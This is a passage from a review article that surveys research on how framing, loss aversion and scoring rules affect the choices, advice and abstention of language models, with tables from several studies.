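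In one scenario, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain frame gives a 60% chance that this "will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss frame gives a 40% chance that it "will not lead to" one. Each scenario also appeared with a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of success. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the action's risk from 1 to 5.

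Seven models produced 6,644 complete sets of answers. The recommendation changed category between the gain frame and the loss frame in 32.4% of the sets, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 42 sets (0.63%). The other changes were all into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 sets, the answer was "uncertain" in the gain frame and "no" in the loss frame. In another 681, it was "yes" in the gain frame and "uncertain" in the loss frame. These two patterns make up 92% of all the changes, so when the advice differed between frames, it was usually one step closer to "no" in the loss frame.

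| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Increase in rated risk under the loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

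GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, is an outlier, as it was in the card experiment. The other six average about 27%, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini.

Random variation explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues reworded 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran them repeatedly on three of the models. Two answers to the same prompt differed in 7% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34%.

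The frame also affected the text of the advice. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which frame had produced which answer. On a five-point scale of how risky the action sounded, the loss-frame answers averaged 3.51 and the gain-frame answers 3.24. The raters also found the loss-frame answers more directive, by a similar margin. They agreed only moderately, so the averages are more trustworthy than any individual rating.

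The frame mattered most when success was unlikely. At a 20% chance of success, the models rated the risk 0.54 points higher in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The difference fell to 0.29 points at a 40% chance, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The models' ratings of their own confidence followed a similar pattern. They were 0.79 points higher in the loss frame at a 20% chance of success, but slightly lower at 80%. So when success was unlikely, the models tended to give more pessimistic advice in the loss frame and to be more confident in it.

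### Loss or just "not"?

The loss frame in this experiment always includes the word "not", and negation alone can change models' answers. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it and others that he should not. A consistent model that opposes the robbery would disagree with the first proposal and agree with the second.

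Many models were inconsistent when the prompt changed from "should" to "should not". Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for an action. By this measure, four small models with downloadable weights supported the actions 24% of the time with "should" and 77% of the time with "should not". Support rose from 25% to 34% for eight commercial models from US companies and fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese models.

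The measure overstates support because a model can reject a prohibition without endorsing the action. Human coders read a sample of the answers and judged that 38% of those counted as support did not support the action. Even so, negation clearly makes some models less consistent.

Zhang and colleagues had no condition that separates negation from loss, but their results allow a partial check. When the chance of success is 20%, the loss frame mentions an 80% chance that the action will not lead to a good outcome. A model that overlooked the "not" would read this as an 80% chance of success, so its risk rating should fall. When the chance of success is 80%, the same mistake would make success look unlikely, so the rating should rise sharply. The ratings rose in both cases, and much more at 20%, so overlooked negations are unlikely to be the main cause of the increase.

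The negative tone of "will not" could still contribute. A better experiment would vary negation and loss separately. It could add a loss frame without negation, such as "a 40% chance that the investment will fail", and a gain frame with negation, such as "a 60% chance that the investment will not fail".

The frame could also carry information, since a user who writes that a treatment has an 80% chance of not working may be expressing doubt about it. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the difference disappeared when the prompt gave both probabilities. This doesn't show whether the model was responding to the wording itself or to the doubt it implied, because a user who gives both probabilities no longer signals doubt. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the experiment shows that the advice is inconsistent but not which version is worse.

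### The subject of the scenario

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether the size of the framing effect depends on the subject matter. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. Each of seven scenarios offered three options worth half a point on average: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. A model that generally gambled on losses would show a similar framing effect in every scenario.

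| Scenario | Chose the safe option, gain frame | Chose the safe option, loss frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −6 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −46 |

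The gaps vary widely, and the career scenario reverses the usual pattern. The frames also often changed the situation as well as its description. In the championship scenario, the game is tied with two minutes left in the gain frame, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss frame. A tied team can win with any lead, so a guaranteed half-point is very valuable. A team 15 points behind will almost certainly lose whether or not the coach prevents another half-point, so it gives up little by gambling. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing the boldest option.

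The career scenario has a similar problem. In the loss frame, the person works in a declining industry with widespread layoffs, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job. In the gain frame, the person has a chance to move into a growing field. Because the two frames describe different payoffs in both scenarios, the gaps of 81 and −46 points could mostly reflect sensible responses to different circumstances.

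The border dispute is a cleaner comparison because a rival state has moved into the same disputed region in both frames and the payoffs are almost the same. Its 42-point gap is more convincing, although the loss frame adds a warning that the territory could be lost permanently. The gap was only 15 points when the same scenario was in French. Payne's results are good evidence that the framing gap in one scenario does little to predict the gap in another, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect of wording alone.

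Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, without a story. Both models rated the options equally good in nearly every run. When required to choose, they always took the certain half-point, in both frames. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. But o3's written solutions give every point the same value, whether it is a gain or an avoided loss, which makes the three options equal by arithmetic. The models may have been solving a maths problem rather than showing a preference.

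Calculating the averages didn't remove the framing effect from the stories. According to Payne, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time in the military scenarios, and it still took more risks in the loss frame. When the options are worth the same on average, the averages give no reason to choose one over the other, so the story can still influence the choice. Payne found no consistent difference between reasoning models and conversational models, although other experiments on risky choice have found one.

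### Famous problems

Many published texts report the results of the disease problem, so a model could reproduce the human pattern from memory. Binz and Schulz raised this concern about GPT-3. On 12 classic psychology problems, it always answered either correctly or with a mistake that people commonly make. But small changes to the problems could ruin its performance. When Binz and Schulz reordered the four cards in a well-known logic puzzle, GPT-3 switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

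*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), another early study of GPT-3, varied the probability in the disease problem. Near the original probability of one third, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11% of the time in the gain frame and 60% in the loss frame. That 49-point gap almost matches the 50 points of the 1981 experiment. Averaged over all the probabilities, the figures were 45% and 74%, a gap of 29 points. A model that had memorised the famous version would behave this way, but the pattern could have other causes.

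The newer models also responded strongly to the most famous sentence, "400 people will die for certain". In the card experiment, this sentence accounted for almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they could read cards. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs with this sentence, and GPT-4o in 66%. Both chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards would have been 3 points or less. The two models may have recognised the disease problem or reacted to the mention of death.

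In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested recognition more directly with gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The prompts used either the classic disease problem or an invented scenario with the same structure. Some presented the choice as a routine task, and others named the psychological effect under study.

When the prompt didn't name the effect, the gap was about 2 points in both scenarios, because the model almost always chose the sure option. When the prompt named it, the gap was 62 points in the classic problem and 79 in the invented one.

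If the model had only been repeating the textbook result, the classic problem should have produced the larger gap. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses. Consistent with this, when the prompt named the effect but also described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing, the gap reversed, to −32 points in the classic problem and −46 in the invented one. This looks more like acting out a role than a stable attitude to losses. However, Bose tested framing on only one model, with one scenario of each type.

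Given Bose's result, the large gaps in the card experiment might be smaller if the same choice came up in the middle of ordinary work. Chandramouli and Gernand told each model in the prompt that it was "a participant in a decision-making study". This is a weaker hint than naming the effect, but they did not test the scenarios without it. Their scenarios also kept the disease problem's numbers, with 600 at risk and a choice between keeping 200 for certain and gambling on keeping all of them.

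The advice experiment is less open to this objection. Its 240 scenarios don't closely resemble the disease problem, and its prompts read like ordinary user requests, apart from the instructions on answer format. It is therefore better evidence that framing affects models in normal use, even though it found few complete reversals.

### Choices without consequences

A model's answers to these scenarios have no consequences. The students in the original disease experiment also made hypothetical choices, but researchers can pay people according to their decisions, as Tversky and Kahneman did in one version of their money problems. A model has no money to lose, so the closest equivalent is a choice that changes its score or limits what it can do later in a task.

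This matters less to a user who only wants advice than to a developer who wants to know whether describing test failures as lost points will improve a model's code. When a user asks for advice, the answer is the behaviour of interest, so it is a practical problem in its own right if the wording of a question changes a recommendation about surgery.

Most of these risky choices also involve options with the same average value, so a model that chooses based on the wording loses nothing on average. They can't show whether a loss frame would make a model reject a clearly better option. Testing that requires gambles that differ in average value, preferably with many unfamiliar amounts and probabilities.

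## Lotteries and estimates of loss aversion

A model that turns down an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 gives up $2.50 on average. Researchers offer a model many gambles like this with different amounts, and use its choices to estimate λ, the weight it gives to a loss relative to an equal gain. Most estimates for recent models are close to 1, compared with roughly 2 for people. But estimates for the same model differ between studies, and some published figures don't measure loss aversion.

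### From gambles to λ

The simplest method is to fix the loss and raise the gain until the model accepts. Suppose a model refuses an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, but accepts when the gain is $13. If it values money in proportion to the amount, its λ is between 1.2 and 1.3. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) instead fixes the gain at $6 and varies the loss. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 gets a λ of 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5.

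A model's answers can vary from run to run, so there may be no single switching point. Most studies therefore fit a curve to the choices. For gambles with an even chance of a gain G or a loss L, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use this one:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L))

Fitting the observed choices gives b₀, b₁ and b₂, and λ is −b₂/b₁. If b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is −0.6, then λ is 1.2. A model with these coefficients accepts a lottery with a possible loss of $10 in 27% of runs when the possible gain is $10, 50% when it is $12 and 82% when it is $15. Doubling b₁ and b₂ leaves λ at 1.2 but raises the acceptance rate for the $15 gain to 95%. λ therefore measures loss aversion separately from how decisively the model chooses, which depends on the size of the coefficients.

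The estimate of loss aversion, λ, also depends on the assumed shape of the value function. Someone who needs a $20 gain to offset a $10 loss has a λ of 2 if value is proportional to money. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the same choice implies a λ of 2^0.88, or 1.84.

### Why gambles with only losses don't reveal λ

Someone must choose between losing $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $5,000. If value is proportional to money, the certain loss is worth −3,500λ and the gamble −4,000λ, so the certain loss is better for any positive λ.

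λ affects only the size of the difference, 500λ. To turn this into a probability of choosing the certain loss, the fit multiplies it by a decisiveness parameter, β. A λ of 2 with a β of 0.001 predicts that the model takes the certain loss 73% of the time, and so does a λ of 1 with a β of 0.002. The choices reveal the product of the two numbers but not either one separately.

Adding gain-only gambles to loss-only ones doesn't help much, because λ doesn't apply to gains. Fitting both kinds together with a single β still produces a λ, but Marks and Vollberg (2026) point out in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that this λ partly reflects how consistently the model follows value among losses compared with gains. Measuring loss aversion requires mixed gambles, which set a possible gain against a possible loss.

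Very consistent choices also make λ hard to interpret. In a stock-trading task, Marks and Vollberg obtained the same λ, 1.106, from three separate sets of choices. The models had never gambled when the possible gain equalled the possible loss, and any λ slightly above 1 predicts that. The figure therefore reflects how the models handled ties and is almost no evidence of how much extra weight they gave to losses. Marks and Vollberg report such estimates but don't interpret them.

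### Estimates for recent models

In their main experiment, in June 2026, Marks and Vollberg tested nine models on gambles with stakes from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times, with 90 choices per run. A third of the choices were between a mixed gamble and a guaranteed £0. The table gives the λ they estimated from these mixed gambles. The last column gives the gain that would offset an even chance of losing £10, calculated from λ and the fitted curvatures.

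| Model | λ | Gain needed to offset a £10 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.03 | £10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | £4.5 |

The same calculation gives £25.1 with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for people. Seven of the nine models need a gain of between £10.1 and £11.2, so they treat gains and losses almost equally. λ alone can be misleading because the fitted value functions also differ in shape. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher λ than Gemini 3 Flash but needs a smaller gain (last column).

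The two outliers are the models whose choices followed average value least well. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when it was worth more than the sure option and 23% of the time when it was worth less. None of the value functions predicted its choices well, so its λ of 1.59 is weak evidence of loss aversion. GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure option.

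GPT-4o-mini was also the model whose advice changed most between the gain and loss frames in the high-stakes experiment. A model can therefore be very sensitive to framing and still have a λ below 1.

Models that weigh gains and losses almost equally can still be cautious about gambles. When the gamble and the sure option had the same average value, most of the nine models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases. They show this caution only when neither option has a higher average value.

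Tak and colleagues also found little sign of loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, when it reasoned before answering. However, a prompt that induced fear made it refuse every gamble.

Models' statements about losses are a poor guide to these choices. Marks and Vollberg asked the same nine models how a win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of them generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at only about −25. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the outcomes together in one prompt. Their ratings then became almost proportional to the amounts. GPT-5-nano no longer rated gains more intensely than losses, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses more intensely. Choosing always involves comparing outcomes, which may be why the asymmetry also largely disappeared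 in the models' choices.

### Why other estimates disagree

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found much larger differences. They gave seven models lotteries that economists had developed for people, and estimated λ values from 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4.00 for GPT-5-mini. The human benchmark for these lotteries is 2.63.

A λ of 0.01 would mean that losing $100 matters as much as winning $1. More likely, the fitting procedure reached a limit because the choices didn't follow the assumed pattern. Wang and colleagues considered a fit unreliable if its predictions missed the observed choice rates by more than 20 percentage points on average, or if it hardly improved on guessing. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed this test. Qwen2.5-7B passed it, so an acceptable fit doesn't guarantee a believable λ.

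Wang and colleagues' method probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5-mini's λ of 4.00 and the values near 1 in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. They told GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but forbade them to calculate expected values. This may show what a model does when it can't rely on arithmetic, but it also blocks the strategy that would make its choices neutral. Their choice rule also has no separate decisiveness parameter, so the parameters for curvature, probability and loss aversion have to account for how consistently each model chooses.

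Comparing estimates for one model is a better check on the methods. Wang and colleagues estimated Qwen2.5-32B's λ at 1.21. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports 1.54 for a compressed version of the same model with a plain prompt. When the prompt gave the model the identity of a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, λ fell to 0.80.

The results of Corazzini and colleagues do not establish that having a name makes the model prefer gains. They used gambles at seven stake sizes, but offered a mixed gamble at only one probability for each size. The loss-side estimates for Joseph and Kelly are also identical round numbers: 0.800 for λ, 0.600 for curvature and 0.700 for the weighting of probabilities. Two independent fits to noisy choices would rarely agree so exactly, so the procedure may have stopped at a limit or a starting value.

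Presentation can also change the estimate of λ within a single study. In a fit to all of Kimi K2.5's choices in the gambling task, λ was 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt and 1.28 when the model saw them all in one list. Wang and colleagues also found that estimates shifted when they replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". If one model has a λ of 1.2 in one experiment and another model has a λ of 1.5 in a different experiment, this is therefore weak evidence that the second model is more loss-averse.

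### Reasoning models and conversational models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while conversational models answer directly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares how the two types choose between gambles. The study tested 20 models, including six intermediate training versions of the open Olmo 3 models, and gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States.

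The experiment uses three pairs of gambles. Ge and colleagues made them similar to classic problems but changed the numbers, so that models couldn't simply recall the published results.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
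| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Ge and colleagues also presented each pair with the amounts as losses. They varied the order of the options and the type of explanation they requested, and asked every question ten times.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost like expected-value maximisers. Their choices had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues group as conversational. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the gambles resemble problems on which people are known not to maximise expected value. The conversational models didn't closely match people either. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices.

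Ge and colleagues also report that framing hardly affected the reasoning models, and that it affected the conversational models much more than people. This finding needs careful interpretation, because their two frames don't describe the same outcomes. The same amounts are wins in one frame and losses in the other, which reverses the better option. In pair 2, a maximiser should take the gamble when the amounts are wins and the certain $3,500 when they are losses. A model that reverses its choice in this way gets the highest score on their measure, frame consistency.

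But the typical human pattern, the reflection effect, also scores highly on this measure. In Kahneman and Tversky's results, 20% of people chose the gamble for gains and 92% chose it for losses, which would score 0.88 out of 1. Ge and colleagues also treat the 360 people as one population, so an even split in both versions would score 1 whatever each person did. The high human score is therefore weak evidence that losses affected people less than they affected the models.

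A low score can also have causes other than framing. A model that always picks the first option scores zero whenever the order stays the same, because it never reverses its choice. Option order strongly influenced the conversational models, so this habit could explain some of their apparent sensitivity to framing. The experiment shows that reasoning models calculate well with both wins and losses, but it is weaker evidence about whether they respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome.

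The experiment also cannot measure loss aversion, because none of the gambles mixes gains with losses. Ge and colleagues still estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ in a secondary analysis and got 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-4.1, the highest and lowest values their procedure allowed. In their main analysis, they leave out λ and estimate decisiveness separately for gains and losses.

### What makes reasoning models different

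Open models allow a closer comparison, because developers often release conversational and reasoning versions of the same model. The conversational versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B chose almost at random among losses, at least when the prompt stated the odds. Their mathematical and reasoning versions chose very decisively. The two versions of Olmo 3 7B differed in the same direction, but by less. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

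These pairs can't show whether the benefit comes from learning mathematics or from writing out the working before answering. The Olmo models provide weak evidence for the second. Developers trained the conversational 7B model from an early version of the reasoning model, which had already had some reasoning training, but it ended up less decisive than that early version. Later training to answer directly may have removed some of the benefit. Tak and colleagues also found that models' preferences were more coherent when the models reasoned before answering.

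Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to maximising average value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. The prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model may have written its choice first, in which case the explanation came too late to affect it. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether asking for the explanation first would change the result.

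### When the odds appear as past results

In practice, a model may have to infer the odds from earlier results. Ge and colleagues tested this case by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might appear as 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0.

All the leading models moved further from maximising average value. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Since GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still did well, the lists must have contained enough information for good choices. The length of the lists probably wasn't the obstacle either, because many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. The smaller open reasoning models also got much worse, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model handles payoff histories well.

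The format reversed GPT-4.1's apparent attitude to losses. With stated odds, its choices were fairly decisive for gains and almost random for losses, and with histories the reverse was true. The fitted model predicted its choices poorly in both formats, but the change in decisiveness for gains was far too large to be sampling noise. A researcher who tested only one format could have mistaken the result for a fixed trait of GPT-4.1.

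People moved in the other direction. When they saw past results, they chose more like a maximiser and became equally decisive about gains and losses.

### Why the same models give inconsistent advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave different recommendations under the gain and loss frames in about a third of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that came close to maximising average value in the lotteries, so the contrast isn't only due to testing different models.

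The most plausible explanation is that a model can calculate the answer to a lottery question. "An 80% chance of $5,000" includes everything needed to work out the average payoff. When a question says only that an investment has a 60% chance of turning out well, the model can't calculate an average because the amounts the user could win or lose aren't given. It has to judge whether the chance is good enough, and the wording can influence that judgement.

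This fits Payne's finding that o3 took more risks in the loss frame even when it had correctly calculated that the options were equal on average. Marks and Vollberg also found a preference for sure options over risky ones with the same average outcome.

The response options also matter. In the advice experiment, a model could answer "uncertain", and nearly all the changes involved that answer. A slight shift in a model's view can move it from "uncertain" to "no", but the same shift might not change a forced choice between two gambles. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never switched directly between "yes" and "no", which looks much more like its stability in the lotteries.

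An experimenter could separate these explanations by presenting the same scenarios with and without the amounts at stake, and allowing "uncertain" as an answer in only half of the prompts. If the amounts made the difference, developers could improve consistency by stating payoffs more fully. If allowing "uncertain" made the difference, the lotteries may have missed some of the framing effect.

### Do more advanced models become more human-like?

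*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the lottery results. The study put classic psychology questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. On six questions about preferences, the advanced large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give the typical human answer when that answer violated expected utility theory. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, the advanced models were instead 41 points more likely to answer rationally.

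One of the preference questions is a true test of framing because its two scenarios offer the same final amounts, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios every time.

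The models differed more on a separate question about loss aversion. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in 88% of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did. The overall trend also includes questions about unknown odds and waiting for rewards, so it isn't specific to loss aversion.

The choice of models and questions explains much of the apparent conflict with Ge and colleagues. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, and "advanced" here means the generation of GPT-4. Several questions came from famous papers, so the stronger models may have been better at recalling the usual human answers. In the framing question, both options have the same average value, whereas in Ge and colleagues' gambles one option is always better. A model could choose by arithmetic when the averages differ but follow the wording when they are equal. Ge and colleagues also found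 that larger open models tended to be closer both to people and to a perfect maximiser, so the two trends can coexist.

Bini and colleagues suggest that advanced models become more human-like partly because developers train them on human ratings of their answers. They didn't test this, and comparing their 12 models can't isolate the effect of that training because all of them had received it.

Bini and colleagues tested whether prompts could make the models more rational. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers on the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. For the three questions about prospect theory, they then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 points compared with the rational-investor prompt alone. They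 attribute the drop to information overload. In Bose's experiment, naming the framing effect greatly widened the gap, which suggests that the summary may instead have cued the answers people usually give.

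## Scoring rules that reward, deduct or allow no answer

A model that may decline to answer a test question has to judge how likely it is to be right, because the question doesn't give the odds as a lottery prompt usually does. The scoring rule determines how high that probability must be for answering to be worthwhile. The rule can reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know or deduct points for a mistake, so researchers can compare a gain frame and a loss frame in the grading itself.

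Few studies have directly compared scoring rules framed as gains with those framed as losses. The clearest comparison, on small open models in November 2026, found more abstention under the gain frame, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. There is much better evidence that many models hardly respond to the size of a penalty but respond strongly to an explicit offer to abstain.

### One rule in two wordings

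Suppose one scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −3 for a wrong answer. A second rule gives 1, 0.75 and 0 respectively. Multiplying the second rule's scores by 4 and subtracting 3 gives the first rule's scores, so the two are payoff-equivalent.

| Chance of being right | Average for answering, deduction version (no answer scores 0) | Average for answering, reward version (no answer scores 0.75) | Better choice |
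|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.60 | No answer |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.75 | Either |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 | Answer |

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake loses L points and no answer scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The penalty needed for a given threshold is therefore L = t/(1 − t), which is 1, 3 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

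In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed adding this threshold and penalty to the questions in ordinary benchmarks. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. The paper lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%, so a model that obeyed the stated 75% threshold would lower its expected score by declining questions on which it was 70% sure.

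Loss aversion predicts more abstention under the deduction version. If value is proportional to points, losses are weighted by λ, and the model treats 0 as its reference point, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct, p, exceeds 3λ/(1 + 3λ), which is 86% when λ is 2. The reward version has no outcomes below 0, so its threshold stays at 75%. A model with a λ of 2 that is 80% sure would answer under the reward version and abstain under the deduction version.

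This prediction depends on the reference point. A model might instead measure outcomes in the reward version from the guaranteed 0.75, so that a right answer is a gain of 0.25 and a wrong one a loss of 0.75. The loss is again three times the gain, so the threshold is 86% in both versions. A model could therefore abstain equally often under the two wordings and still be loss-averse.

### The direct comparison

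Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested both wordings on four small open models. OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B were each tested in three versions, taken from successive stages of post-training. All 12 versions answered 500 short factual questions under each wording. The main measure was the abstention rate, the share of replies that a larger model judged not to attempt an answer.

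| What the prompt said about abstaining | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Answer only if more than 75% confident: right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −3 | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%: right 1, "I don't know" 0.75, wrong 0 | 35% |
| Abstain if below 75%, with 75% credit for abstaining | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain (no points) | 10% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no points or threshold) | 55% |
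| Abstain if below 75%, with 75% credit, and reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The models abstained 11 percentage points more often when "I don't know" scored 0.75 than when a mistake scored −3. Loss aversion predicts either no difference or one in the opposite direction.

But the prompts also gave different instructions. The deduction prompt told the model when to answer, and the reward prompt told it when to say "I don't know". The prompt with no points also told the model when to answer, and the model abstained only 10% of the time. The form of the instruction could therefore account for some or all of the 11-point difference.

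Both prompts also stated the 75% threshold. A model that followed it would not need to consider the points, so their framing would have little opportunity to affect its behaviour. The comparison shows that two versions of the same rule can produce different behaviour in these models, but it does not show that the framing caused the difference.

### What changed abstention

A model that follows the rule should abstain more as the threshold rises. When Moon raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, using the wording that gives partial credit for abstaining, abstention fell by 5.5 points. With the "I abstain" line added, abstention fell by 0.8 points. It was already 93% at the lower threshold with that line, so it had little room to rise. But abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line.

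The decisions on individual questions were often inconsistent too. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at a 50% threshold should not answer it at 90%. Across five thresholds, the versions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

The size of the deduction had no clear effect either. In a separate test, Moon told the released OLMo 3 only the points for each outcome, without a threshold. The model answered 40% of questions when the deduction for a mistake was 1 point, 42% when it was 3 and 46% when it was 4.

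Offering abstention had a much larger effect. The "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt had no scoring rule. The line both names a way to decline and restricts the format of the reply, but the naming probably caused the increase. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no limit on format, raised it to 55%.

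Moon also cites two results on other models that fit this picture. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where even a poor guess is worth making. Zong and colleagues (2026) found that the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions much more than the penalty for errors did. This doesn't establish a preference for the gain frame, because raising the reward and raising the penalty each change the payoffs, whereas a test of framing would describe the same rule in two ways.

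Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with almost no inconsistent decisions. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions at a 75% threshold, up from about 5%.

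### Larger models

These small models were far behind the leading ones of late 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four stronger reasoning models on 4,326 factual questions. The test used the reward wording, and all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives the average score per question, converted to the scale on which abstaining scores 0. The scores for penalties of 3 and 9 are as Moon quotes them.

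| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
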